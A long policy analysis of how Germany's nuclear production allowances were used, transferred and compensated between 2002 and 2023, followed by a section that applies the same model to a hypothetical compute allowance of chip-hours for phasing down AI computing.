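The figures suggest that EnBW had done this at Neckarwestheim 1. The atw report gives each reactor's energy availability, the share of its maximum output that it was technically able to generate. Comparing this with what the reactor generated shows how much of that available output the owner left unused.

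| Neckarwestheim 1 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Could have generated | 92% of maximum | 78% of maximum |
| Did generate | 70% of maximum | 57% of maximum |

No other German reactor had a gap of more than about five percentage points in either year. At Neckarwestheim 2, on the same site, the gap was less than one point. Grid operators sometimes ask reactors to lower their output, and Biblis A ran at about 750 megawatts on several weekends in 2008 because of this. But such requests can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 points at one reactor two years in a row.

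The unused output came to roughly 2.9 TWh net over the two years. Neckarwestheim 1 had 6.46 TWh left at the end of 2008. Without the restraint, it would have had about 3.5 TWh left. At the plant's 2006 output, that would have run out around the end of July 2009, before the election.

EnBW's chief executive had denied "election tactics" in December 2006, and these figures could be consistent with that denial. EnBW's request for volume from Neckarwestheim 2 was pending until June 2008, and the company needed the older reactor to have some volume left in case the ministry agreed. But output stayed low after the ministry refused, at 4.4 TWh in 2009 compared with 6.2 TWh in 2006. EnBW was probably waiting for the minister's consent or a new law, whichever came first.

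The evidence against RWE is much weaker for the years before 2009. Biblis A generated nearly as much electricity as it could in 2008, and its long standstill in 2007 had a technical cause.

### Buying what Stade had left

Besides running Biblis A at part load, RWE bought the unused volume of Stade in May 2010. Stade was a small reactor near Hamburg that E.ON had closed on 14 November 2003. It had generated 18.39 of its 23.18 TWh, and the remaining 4.79 TWh would have run Stade for about eleven more months. Because the volume had no expiry date, E.ON could keep it for more than six years without deciding where to use it.

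Biblis A was by then the oldest reactor still running in Germany, but Stade was older, having started commercial operation in 1972 to Biblis A's 1975. The transfer from Stade therefore legally counted as old-to-new, and a notice was enough. The volume moved on 11 May 2010, according to *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2010* (Bredberg, Hutter and colleagues, 2011).

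This was the first transfer from an older reactor to a newer one since the Act came into force eight years earlier. Parliament had favoured such transfers partly for safety, but Stade's volume helped keep the country's oldest running reactor open. The rule depended only on the two reactors' start dates, so it could not prevent this.

RWE could buy only from E.ON. Stade and Obrigheim were the only plants older than Biblis A, and Obrigheim's leftover 0.11 gigawatt-hours went back to Philippsburg 1. E.ON was in a much stronger position. Because Stade was older than all 17 running reactors, E.ON could transfer its volume to any of them, including its own Isar 1, which was due to close in 2011.

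The companies kept the price secret. Energia.gr's *E.ON has right to reclaim nuclear power quota sold to RWE* cites a press report that put it between €100 million and €1 billion, which would be at least €21 per megawatt-hour. The profit estimate that Deutsche Umwelthilfe used in 2006 would make the volume worth about €180 million, which fits the press report but does not confirm it. E.ON's chief executive, Johannes Teyssen, described the financial impact as limited.

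Teyssen also said that E.ON could reclaim the same amount of volume if it considered this economically and strategically reasonable. The deal was therefore partly a loan, which suited two companies that both expected more volume soon. RWE said it wanted to avoid a "point of no return" before the government presented its energy plan, and E.ON said it was selling in anticipation of a long-term solution for the reactors.

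RWE announced that the purchase would cover about six months of full-load operation. It probably did not need all of this to get through 2010, because at 45 per cent load Biblis A's own 4.2 TWh would have lasted eleven months from the restart. Stade's volume allowed RWE to run the reactor harder, and the reactor averaged 66 per cent of capacity while on line that year. The purchase also gave RWE a reserve in case parliament took longer than promised.

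Biblis B was running low as well. On 30 June, when it had 5.9 TWh left, RWE gave it 8.1 TWh of the Mülheim-Kärlich credit.

### The extra volume of 2010

The Bundestag passed the extension on 28 October 2010, and it took effect on 14 December. Parliament kept the output limits and the transfer rules, but added a second column of electricity volumes to the annex of the Atomic Energy Act. Reactors that had gone into service by the end of 1980 received enough volume to run for another eight years, and the others enough for another fourteen.

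| | Original volume (TWh) | Left at the end of 2010 (TWh) | Extra volume (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | 62.0 | 4.3 | 68.6 |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 57.4 | 0.2 | 51.0 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 236.0 | 120.6 | 139.8 |
| All 17 running reactors | 2,484.2 | 881.6 | 1,804.3 |

The running reactors' remaining volume tripled. The newer reactors received somewhat less than the headline fourteen years' worth of production. Neckarwestheim 2's extra volume was 10.0 TWh for each of those years, compared with 11.1 TWh a year under the formula of 2000, so at the old rate the extra volume would have lasted 12.6 years. The older reactors received almost the same yearly amount as before.

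On paper, both owners had gained by waiting. At the end of 2010, Neckarwestheim 1 had enough of its old allowance left for ten days at full load, and then it received another 51 TWh. Biblis A could now generate 72.9 TWh, more than the 62 TWh it had started the phase-out with eleven years earlier.

Extending Biblis A's life required upgrades costing €600 per kilowatt, or about €700 million, according to environment ministry data used in *German nuclear policy reconsidered* by Fürsch, Lindenberger and colleagues. That is roughly €10 per megawatt-hour of extra output. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's estimate implies a profit of about €37 per megawatt-hour, so the extension would probably have paid off even after a fuel tax that took half of that profit.

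After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the oldest reactors to stop, and parliament cancelled the extra volume that summer. Biblis A had generated another 2.1 TWh by then but had used none of its extra 68.6 TWh. It also had 2.2 TWh of its older allowance left, a little less than half of what RWE had bought from Stade.

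## Krümmel after 2011: selling the allowance of a closed reactor

From August 2011, each German reactor still running had to stop on a fixed closing date or when its production volume ran out, whichever came first. Parliament had cancelled the extra volume of 2010, immediately ended the right of eight reactors to operate, and set a closing date for each of the other nine. It kept the volumes of the 2002 Act and the rules for transferring them.

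*Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2022* (Bredberg, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) lists the closures that followed. The table groups them by operator. PreussenElektra is E.ON's nuclear subsidiary.

| Right to operate ended | PreussenElektra | RWE | EnBW | Vattenfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2011 | Isar 1, Unterweser | Biblis A, Biblis B | Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1 | Brunsbüttel, Krümmel |
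| 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld | | | |
| End of 2017 | | Gundremmingen B | | |
| End of 2019 | | | Philippsburg 2 | |
| End of 2021 | Grohnde, Brokdorf | Gundremmingen C | | |
| End of 2022, later 15 April 2023 | Isar 2 | Emsland | Neckarwestheim 2 | |

Seven of the eight reactors closed in 2011 had started up by 1980. In March 2011, the government had already ordered those seven off the grid for three months (Bredberg, Faas and colleagues, 2021, *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2020*). The eighth, Krümmel, was younger but had hardly run since a transformer fire in June 2007. Vattenfall restarted it in June 2009, but another transformer soon short-circuited.

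### How a closing date strands volume

Krümmel had an unusually large allowance left because it had been idle for four years. In August 2011, 88.25 TWh of its original 158.22 TWh remained. This figure follows from Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), the settlement that the government and the utilities signed in March 2021. At the yearly rate used to set its allowance, Krümmel could have run for another nine years on the remainder. If it had run normally from mid-2007, it would have used about 40 TWh of that remainder by the time it closed.

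The 2002 Act had protected owners in exactly this situation, because a reactor that stood still lost no volume. After August 2011 Krümmel's owners could no longer generate the electricity there. They could use the volume only at another reactor, and only while that reactor both needed it and was still allowed to run:

> volume a reactor can take from others = its output until its closing date − its own remaining volume

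At the rate assumed in 2000, Grohnde's own 200.90 TWh would have lasted until early 2017. The reactor had to close by the end of 2021, so it could use volume from other reactors for at most about five years. By the same calculation, Isar 2 could use such volume from the spring of 2020 to the end of 2022. A reactor that generated less than the negotiators had assumed needed less from others. Philippsburg 2 closed at the end of 2019 with unused volume, and EnBW later transferred almost 1.7 TWh of it elsewhere.

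As the closing dates approached, the running reactors had less time to use the allowances of closed ones. At the start of 2021, Krümmel, Brunsbüttel and Mülheim-Kärlich still held at least 104.7 TWh between them. The six reactors then running generated 69.1 TWh in 2021, and the last three generated 34.7 TWh in 2022. The gross total was 103.8 TWh, which includes the electricity the power stations used themselves. Even if the six reactors had had no allowances of their own, they could not have used everything the three closed reactors held.

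### One large customer

Vattenfall was in the worst position of the four companies. It owned half of Krümmel and two thirds of Brunsbüttel, and both had closed. All it had left was a fifth of Brokdorf, which PreussenElektra ran.

Vattenfall also had few possible buyers. RWE had more volume from Mülheim-Kärlich than it could use at its own reactors. EnBW needed little and took 2 TWh from Krümmel. The only large customer left was PreussenElektra, which had three large reactors running until 2021 or 2022 and would need outside volume for all of them. PreussenElektra also owned the other half of Krümmel, so it was Vattenfall's partner in the company that held the volume.

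Krümmel had started commercial operation in March 1984, before Grohnde, Brokdorf and Isar 2, so every transfer counted as old-to-new and required only a notice. Still, none of Krümmel's allowance was transferred for almost eight years. The first transfer, of 10 TWh to Grohnde, took effect on 11 July 2019.

Four more transfers followed in 2020. Isar 2 received 6 TWh on 5 February and Brokdorf 5 TWh on 21 February. Grohnde received 3 TWh on 7 October, and Brokdorf another 5 TWh on 17 December. These 19 TWh equalled almost 30 per cent of Germany's nuclear output that year. The next table adds the 2021 transfers, taken from the federal *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung 2021*.

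| From Krümmel to | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar 2 | | 6.00 | 19.29 | 25.29 |
| Grohnde | 10.00 | 3.00 | 9.60 | 22.60 |
| Brokdorf | | 10.00 | 2.33 | 12.33 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | | | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Total** | **10.00** | **19.00** | **33.22** | **62.22** |

The volume from Krümmel was enough to run Isar 2 for more than two years and Grohnde for about two. PreussenElektra took it in portions, which made sense because any allowance left over at the closing date might be worthless. Brokdorf received 0.5 TWh on 12 November 2021 and, two weeks later, another 0.145 TWh from Philippsburg 2. Together, these transfers covered less than three weeks of generation at Brokdorf, which had to close on 31 December.

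Both sides were under pressure, because Vattenfall's volume would become worthless by the end of 2022 at the latest, and PreussenElektra would have had to stop fully staffed reactors before their closing dates if it ran out of volume. In the 2021 settlement, the companies agreed to make some transfers under interim contracts before the settlement took effect, so that the reactors would have enough volume in time.

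### Did a co-owner have to pay?

The company that ran Krümmel, a partnership of Vattenfall and PreussenElektra, charged for the 39 TWh it transferred between July 2019 and January 2021. PreussenElektra sued both Vattenfall and the joint company in the Hamburg regional court over the implications of its half ownership of Krümmel.

In its 2016 judgment on the closing dates, the Constitutional Court had assigned the volumes of jointly owned reactors to their shareholders in proportion to their stakes, to work out how much of its volume each group could still use. On that basis, the Court expected that E.ON could use all of its volume, including its share from the jointly owned reactors, but that Vattenfall and RWE could not use all of theirs. PreussenElektra and Vattenfall could not agree on what the assignment meant for dealings between them.

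The Court's reasoning gave PreussenElektra a good argument. The Court had counted half of Krümmel's volume as E.ON's when it decided that E.ON needed no compensation, so it would be hard to justify making E.ON buy that same volume from a company it shared with a competitor. But the Act assigned volumes to reactors, not shareholders, so only the joint company could transfer Krümmel's volume. The Court had also been judging a statute and had not decided what rights the two partners had against each other.

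Because of the closing dates, a lot of money depended on this question. The parties later agreed on a price of €13.92 per megawatt-hour for part of the volume. If the joint company sold volume at that price and the two owners shared the proceeds equally, PreussenElektra would get half of its payment back as a shareholder. If each owner could instead freely use its own half, PreussenElektra would pay only for what it took beyond 44.12 TWh.

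| Volume PreussenElektra takes | Net cost if the joint company sells | Net cost if each owner controls its half |
|---|---|---|
| 37 TWh | €258 million | nothing |
| 57.12 TWh | €398 million | €181 million |
| All 88.25 TWh | €614 million | €614 million |

The partners' disagreement mattered only because other reactors could not use all of Krümmel's volume. They were arguing about who owned the unusable part. If the joint company sold the volume, they shared the loss equally. If each partner controlled its own half, the loss fell on Vattenfall alone, because PreussenElektra had reactors that could use its half and Vattenfall had almost none.

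They were also negotiating without knowing what the state would pay. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Constitutional Court found in September 2020 that it had never taken effect. Vattenfall had little reason to sell cheaply if it could hope for more from the government.

### The settlement of March 2021

The government ended both disputes in a single contract with the four companies. The contract allowed PreussenElektra and Vattenfall to each dispose of their own share of the volume at Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, including retroactively, and barred the joint companies from charging them for it. The parties expressly left open whether the shares were a matter of contract, company law or property.

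The joint company therefore had to repay, without interest, what it had received for the 39 TWh, but the transfers remained valid. Vattenfall owned a fifth of Brokdorf, which had received 10 TWh, so the parties counted 2 TWh as coming from Vattenfall's half of Krümmel and the other 37 TWh as coming from PreussenElektra's half. PreussenElektra had to declare an end to its Hamburg lawsuit before the repayment fell due.

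The repayment clause gives the date and size of each transfer but no prices. PreussenElektra's *Geschäftsbericht 2022* reports a total of €548.1 million in 2021 income from the new law, the settlement and the volume it passed on to Grohnde. Because that figure combines all three, it can't be used to work out what a megawatt-hour cost. The report also shows that PreussenElektra, which had objected to paying the jointly owned Krümmel, earned money by passing volume on to Grohnde, another jointly owned reactor.

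The contract sets a price of €13.92 per megawatt-hour for new sales. PreussenElektra bought 13 TWh from Vattenfall's half at that price, for €181 million before tax. It had refused to pay more for volume that was not its own, and Vattenfall had refused to accept less. PreussenElektra's 2022 accounts are consistent with this price. It wrote off €113.9 million that year, almost all of it for volume used at Isar 2. At €13.92 per megawatt-hour, that amount would cover 8.2 TWh, close to PreussenElektra's 8.7 TWh share of the reactor's output.

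The next table shows what happened to Krümmel's 88.25 TWh under the settlement.

| Share | Use | TWh |
|---|---|---|
| PreussenElektra | Already moved by January 2021, payment refunded | 37.00 |
| | Moved later, free of charge | 7.12 |
| Vattenfall | Moved to Brokdorf for its own fifth | 3.10 |
| | Sold to PreussenElektra | 13.00 |
| | Moved to EnBW's Neckarwestheim 2 | 2.00 |
| | Never used | 26.02 |

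PreussenElektra could therefore transfer all of its half of Krümmel's allowance. It also received its third of Brunsbüttel's remaining 11 TWh free of charge. Vattenfall could transfer only 41 per cent of its half of Krümmel's allowance and none of its share of Brunsbüttel's.

### Paying for volume nobody could use

In 2016 the judges had left parliament to decide the form and amount of compensation for Vattenfall and RWE. The parties fixed both in the settlement. The state would pay €33.22 per megawatt-hour, a price the parties said was based on current market conditions.

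| Volume | TWh | Paid by the state | Paid by PreussenElektra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall, Krümmel, unusable | 28.02 | €930.9 million | |
| Vattenfall, Brunsbüttel, unusable | 7.33 | €243.6 million | |
| Vattenfall, Krümmel, sold | 13.00 | €250.9 million | €181.0 million |
| RWE, Mülheim-Kärlich, unusable | 25.90 | €860.4 million | |
| **Total** | **74.26** | **€2,285.8 million** | **€181.0 million** |

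For the 13 TWh that Vattenfall sold, the state paid it €19.30 per megawatt-hour, the difference between the sale price and the €33.22 compensation for volume it could not use. Without this supplement, Vattenfall would have received more by selling nothing and claiming the full compensation. With it, the company received the same amount either way, and the state saved the €181 million that PreussenElektra paid. Vattenfall received €1,606 million altogether from the state and PreussenElektra, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's two-page summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

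The 2 TWh for Neckarwestheim 2 came from volume that the state had already agreed to pay Vattenfall for. EnBW owed the state the €13.92 per megawatt-hour, but only for electricity the reactor generated with that volume. The ministry expected this to save the state up to €28 million. EnBW probably used the full 2 TWh, since it went on looking for more volume for the same reactor in 2022.

PreussenElektra, the only large buyer, offered no more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour, but this is a poor measure of what Vattenfall had lost, because PreussenElektra had almost no competition and was bidding for volume that would soon expire. Parliament had created both conditions by setting the closing dates. Under the 2002 Act, Vattenfall could have generated the electricity itself or waited for a better offer, so the profit from generating it is a better guide. The estimate that Deutsche Umwelthilfe used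 in 2006 implies a profit of about €37 per megawatt-hour, close to the settlement price of €33.22. Press reports implied that RWE paid at least €21 for Stade's leftover volume in 2010, before there were any closing dates.

The payment covered any claim to interest since August 2011, so the companies received nothing extra for waiting almost ten years. They also had to end all their lawsuits over the closing dates, including the arbitration case that Vattenfall had brought against Germany at the World Bank's investment tribunal. They could not transfer volume the state had paid for, except for the 2 TWh that EnBW could take. They also could not ask for more money if some of their other volume turned out to be unusable, so PreussenElektra carried the risk of having acquired more than it could use.

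Electricity prices began to climb steeply at the end of 2021 and rose further after Russia invaded Ukraine. PreussenElektra's total revenue in 2022 was about €147 per megawatt-hour generated, more than ten times what it had paid Vattenfall per megawatt-hour for the right to generate. The €33.22 reflected the market of early 2021 and would have looked low a year later, although by then only three reactors were left to use any volume.

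### The last transfers

The closed reactors' unused allowances now became useful. In February 2022, RWE transferred 1.64 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich and 0.30 TWh from the newly closed Gundremmingen C to Emsland. In September, EnBW transferred 1.47 TWh from Philippsburg 2 to Neckarwestheim 2 and 0.06 TWh, about two days of generation, to RWE's Emsland.

In December the transfers became very small as the companies collected leftover allowances to get through the year. According to Bredberg and colleagues, Isar 2 received 0.296 TWh from Brokdorf and Grohnde, and Neckarwestheim 2 received 0.51 TWh from Isar 2 in two transfers. On 16 December Neckarwestheim 2 also received 2.308 GWh from Brokdorf, enough to run it for less than two hours. An amendment in force from 9 December let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023 without any allowances, but the transfers after 9 December suggest that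 operators still had to cover their output up to 31 December.

These transfers also bear on Wieland's argument that a reactor could pass on only its own original volume. Brokdorf was still receiving volume from other reactors in November 2021, so it had presumably used up its own by then. A year later its owners passed on 0.196 TWh. The federal office entered the transfers in its register, so in practice it allowed volume to be transferred twice. Each transfer went to a newer reactor, so the chain did not get around the consent rule.

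### The account at the end

At the end of 2010, the running reactors had 881.6 TWh of their 2002 allowance left, and Mülheim-Kärlich had about 99 TWh. The balance for the whole phase-out is this total minus the allowance that the owners of the closed reactors could not transfer to other reactors.

| | TWh |
|---|---|
| Volume granted from 1 January 2000 | 2,623.3 |
| Generated by the end of 2010 | about 1,643 |
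| Generated from 2011 to 2022 | about 921 |
| Never used: Krümmel | 26.0 |
| Never used: Mülheim-Kärlich | 25.9 |
| Never used: Brunsbüttel | 7.3 |

The three reactors' unused volume was 59.3 TWh, or 2.3 per cent of the total. Despite the closing dates, the owners therefore generated about 2,564 TWh, nearly 98 per cent of what the negotiators had granted in 2000. Any small remainders at other reactors would raise the unused volume and lower the output by the same amount.

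The electricity generated in early 2023 is additional, because it did not count against any volume. The last three reactors could have generated about 11 TWh by running at full power until 15 April, but they produced less because they were limited to the fuel they already had. The extension did not add value to Krümmel's unused volume, because nobody needed that volume.

Most of the volume stayed at the reactor that had received it. The next table lists the main transfers since 2002. The figure for Mülheim-Kärlich is based on the assumption that RWE transferred all the volume the state did not pay for. The table excludes transfers from the other reactors that closed in 2011.

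| From | To | Years | TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mülheim-Kärlich | Biblis B, Gundremmingen C, Emsland and possibly others on its list | 2010–2022 | 81.4 |
| Krümmel | Isar 2, Grohnde, Brokdorf, Neckarwestheim 2 | 2019–2021 | 62.2 |
| Philippsburg 1 | Obrigheim | 2002 | 5.5 |
| Stade | Biblis A | 2010 | 4.8 |
| Brunsbüttel | Brokdorf | 2021 | 3.7 |
| Remainders from five reactors | The last reactors running | 2021–2022 | 2.8 |
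| **Total** | | | **160.3** |

About 6 per cent of the total volume changed reactors in this way. The government used its power to consent only for the transfer to Obrigheim, which made up about 3 per cent of the volume moved. RWE also moved about 15 TWh, and possibly more, from Mülheim-Kärlich to the older reactors Biblis B and Gundremmingen C, as its special list allowed. The volume from Krümmel, Stade and Brunsbüttel and the later remainders all went to newer reactors, as parliament had wanted in 2002. But very little of the total came from the expected trade, in which owners would close old reactors early to supply better ones. Mülheim-Kärlich had not run since 1988, and owners transferred the volume from Krümmel and Brunsbüttel because parliament had closed those reactors. Of the reactors in the table, Stade comes closest to the original idea, but its volume went to the oldest reactor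 still running.

All the reactors are now being dismantled, as BASE (2026) reports, so the unused volume has no possible use left.

### How far volume replaced cash

Mülheim-Kärlich is the best test, because RWE received its 107.25 TWh in exchange for dropping a damages claim. The whole credit would be worth €3.56 billion at the settlement price of €33.22 per MWh, or €1.49 billion at the €13.92 that PreussenElektra paid. Both prices are from 2021, and RWE used much of the credit at other times, so these values are only a rough guide to RWE's actual gain.

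RWE could use about three quarters of the credit to generate electricity elsewhere at no cost to the state, as the negotiators had intended. For the remaining quarter, the federal government paid €860 million, twenty-one years after it had agreed to settle the claim without a cash payment, although the original lawsuit had been against Rhineland-Palatinate.

Across all the reactors, the state paid about €2.3 billion because of volume that Vattenfall and RWE could not use themselves. It paid a separate €142.5 million to companies that had invested in reliance on the 2010 extension. The owners already had the right to run their reactors in 2000, so the allowances let them keep part of what they had. The allowances spared the state a claim for the years of operation they did not cover. Nobody put a price on that claim, because the companies accepted the deal and never sued over it. The state's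 saving therefore cannot be calculated by multiplying €33.22 per MWh by all 2,623 TWh, which would give €87 billion.

Until 2011 the allowances completely took the place of cash compensation. The government had to pay only because parliament then added closing dates that kept two of the four companies from using the allowances they had received. The unused 59.3 TWh would have kept the last three reactors running for less than two more years at their 2022 output. In 2000 the government had accepted not knowing when the last reactor would close, and the settlement largely paid for its later decision to fix that date.

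## A compute allowance: measuring, allocating and metering chip-hours

Suppose several governments agreed to phase down AI computing and offered the owners of AI chips the bargain Germany offered its utilities. Each large data centre would receive a compute allowance, a fixed number of chip-hours it could use before it had to stop. A chip-hour is one hour of use of an AI chip with a stated reference performance. Owners would get no cash, but they would keep their chips and could earn money with them for a while longer. Nobody has tried this, but researchers have already drafted chip agreements, permit schemes and ways to measure computing.

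### What an allowance would replace

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed draft agreement on AI chips so far. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until this can be done safely. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and limits training, the computing that creates a model. Inference, the computing that runs a finished model, could continue.

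The draft measures the capacity of chips against Nvidia's H100. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. This is a data centre where outside inspectors count the chips and check how the owner uses them.

| Rule in the draft | Limit or deadline |
|---|---|
| Largest group of chips outside a monitored facility | 16 H100-equivalents |
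| Training that needs approval and monitoring | above 10²² operations |
| Further training of existing models | banned above 10²³ operations |
| All other training | banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Finding, listing and consolidating the chips | 120 days after entry into force |
| Updating the list | at least every 90 days |
| Notice before moving chips | 14 days |

Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages, starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days.

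Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay in place, while the owner of a smaller group of chips might have to move them into someone else's building and use them remotely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the 2025 size limits and mentions surrendering chips only as a possible penalty after a violation. Scher and colleagues republished the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026.

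Many owners would still lose a lot. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. For the United States, Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. A compute allowance could replace that payment and make the stop less sudden, but the monitored facilities would still be needed to count chip-hours.

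### Permit schemes already proposed

At least three published proposals would make the right to compute tradable. All three borrow from emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits. None uses the German model of a single free allowance that the state never renews, and nobody else appears to have proposed it for computing.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) describes a scheme in which a regulator would cap the computing available for high-stakes training in each period and auction permits for it. A developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing.

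In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends as "Plan A", countries cap their total production of robots and computing hardware. They auction permits to build either one and pay the revenue to citizens, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, it limits growth to one doubling a year. That would slow the growth of AI computing but not phase it down.

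*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) comes closest to the German approach because companies would receive their allowances free. But the regulator would issue new allowances every year, and they would cover only inference for customers. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think capping it would harm research.

They calculate how much computing a company would choose to do under their scheme:

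> computing used = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Here *a* is the running cost of a unit of computing, *b* is the price of a permit for it, and *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves the company's results. Without the scheme, *b* is zero. A company that uses a permit gives up the income from selling it, so it computes less. If *k* is 1 and permits cost as much as running the chips, it computes 29 per cent less. The formula does not include the size of the company's allowance, because Bornstein and Bedi assume a fixed permit price. Their result therefore does not help in deciding how many permits to hand out.

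They prefer a benchmark for that. Each company's allowance would be its recent computing multiplied by a standard for the power needed per operation, so a company that exactly met the standard could carry on as before. They expect total computing to fall as the standard tightens over time, but the number of operations would not fall if chips improved just as quickly.

They also describe a simpler method called grandfathering, which multiplies past use by a factor below one. If a regulator reapplied a factor of 0.75 each year, the allowances would add up to three years of past use. Computing would fall by a quarter in the first year and to 24 per cent of its old level by the fifth, but would never quite reach zero. A German-style allowance of the same total would let an owner continue at the old rate for three years and then run out. The German-style allowance therefore suits governments that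 want a definite end and can accept little or no reduction at the start.

### Chip-hours, operations or electricity

Germany set each reactor's allowance in terawatt-hours, a unit that meant the same in 2020 as in 2000. Computing has no unit that stable. The three realistic choices for a compute allowance are performance-weighted chip-hours, arithmetic operations, and electricity.

A regulator needs a reference chip to count chip-hours. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip with twice that speed would use up two chip-hours every hour. Christoph points out that cloud providers already track the use of their chips by the hour.

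Chip-hours do not measure how hard a chip worked. Weighting them by arithmetic speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues consider these less important than speed, although their definition of a 16-chip group includes a memory limit. Memory and connections matter more for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both in a new measure from the research group Epoch AI. If the weights left them out, owners could get more out of the same allowance by choosing chips with plenty of memory.

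Counting operations would measure the work itself, but an outsider can't easily check the count. An inspector would have to rely on the owner's declarations, perhaps rerunning some of the declared jobs to test them. Number format also matters, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues would count the higher of the actual operations and their 16-bit equivalent.

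Electricity is the easiest to measure, and Bornstein and Bedi chose it for their allowances. But as chips become more efficient, the same amount of electricity powers more computing. A data centre's meter also includes the electricity used by cooling and ordinary computers. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, a total that includes much besides AI.

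Better algorithms are a problem for all three units. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year.

Chip-hours look like the best compromise because they cover both training and inference, and an inspector can count chips and check whether they are switched on. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw less need to limit inference, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. But by November 2026, Dean and Larsen argued in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a slowdown had to limit companies' internal use of AI models for such research.

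### A worked allocation

The German formula multiplied the years left of a reactor's 32-year life by its yearly output in good years. For chips it becomes:

> compute allowance = number of chips × 8,760 hours a year × reference use × (standard life − years elapsed)

Suppose a data centre has had 100,000 H100s for two years and used them 60 per cent of the time. If the government sets a standard life of five years, the chips have three years left, and the allowance is 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours a year × 0.6 × 3 years, or 1.58 billion chip-hours. It lasts three years if the owner keeps using the chips 60 per cent of the time, and 1.8 years if they run constantly.

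The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which by its figures would take 16 H100s two years to reach, or about 280,000 chip-hours. This one data centre's allowance would therefore be enough for some 5,600 training runs of that size. An allowance limits only an owner's total computing, so governments would need a separate rule if they also wanted to prevent particular kinds of training.

The next table varies one assumption at a time. The last column shows how long the allowance would last if the owner kept using the chips 60 per cent of the time.

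| Assumption changed | Allowance (billion chip-hours) | Years it would last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| Standard life of four years | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| Standard life of six years | 2.10 | 4.0 |
| Uplift of 5.5 per cent, as in Germany | 1.66 | 3.2 |
| Reference use of 93 per cent | 2.44 | 4.7 |

Adding one year to a chip's standard life increases the allowance by a third. At the Emsland reactor, which had 20.5 years left, an extra year would have added only 5 per cent. A dispute over lifetimes would therefore affect a much larger share of the total than it did in Germany.

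The 93 per cent in the last row depends on what counts as use. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company report, 7 per cent of computing capacity is idle, meaning switched off, held in reserve or not yet in service. Everything else counts as used, even if a chip spends part of the hour waiting for data. A stricter definition might give 60 per cent for the same data centre. Whichever definition the government chose, it would have to use the same one later to measure how fast the owner used up the allowance.

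The baseline year matters even more, because the stock of chips is growing fast. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, another Epoch AI analysis. An owner whose stock had grown at that pace to 100,000 chips would have had about 30,000 a year earlier. Averaging the best five years, as Germany did, would credit this owner with only 29,000 chips. The resulting allowance would last less than a third as long as one based on the current stock.

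The German average worked because a reactor's capacity hardly changed in the 1990s. For chips, it would make more sense to count the current stock and use past years only to set the reference use. Each batch of the owner's chips would also need its own start date. At that pace of growth, the chips' average age would be only about ten months, so treating them all as two years old would take more than a year off their standard life.

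### Why owners would inflate their recorded use

If owners knew that next year would be the baseline, they would keep their chips as busy as possible. In the example, raising use from 60 to 90 per cent for one year would take 263 million extra chip-hours and add 788 million to the allowance. The owner already has the chips, so the main cost would be electricity. The extra work would not need to be useful, since a chip running meaningless calculations would still be logged as busy.

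German owners could not raise their output to gain a larger allowance, because their baseline years were already over. A government could likewise choose a baseline for chips that ended before it announced the scheme. But German power stations had measured their output during the baseline years, whereas no outside inspector was checking chip use in the years a government would choose. Cloud companies' bills would be decent evidence of what they had rented out. For computing that a company did for its own research, the government would have to rely mostly on the company's own logs.

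It could avoid the problem by giving every chip the same reference use, whatever its owner had recorded. This would be unfair to owners who had kept their chips unusually busy, but nobody would gain anything by running meaningless work.

Owners could still gain by buying chips before the count. If every chip were credited with 60 per cent of the hours in a five-year life, each new H100 would bring its owner 26,280 chip-hours. The date of the count would therefore also have to be earlier than the announcement. Germany did not have this problem, because nobody could build a reactor during the talks.

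### What could serve as the meter

German law limited the electricity that reactors generated, and sealed meters recorded exactly that quantity. A data centre sends out text, images and code, whose volume is a poor measure of the chip-hours used to produce them, so inspectors would have to measure activity inside the data centre.

| Method | State in 2025–2026 | Nearest part of the German system |
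|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Could start at once, given access | The list of reactors in the Act |
| Power sensors | Sensors exist, but using them to account for computing is still a proposal | The electricity meter |
| Network taps | Proposed | None |
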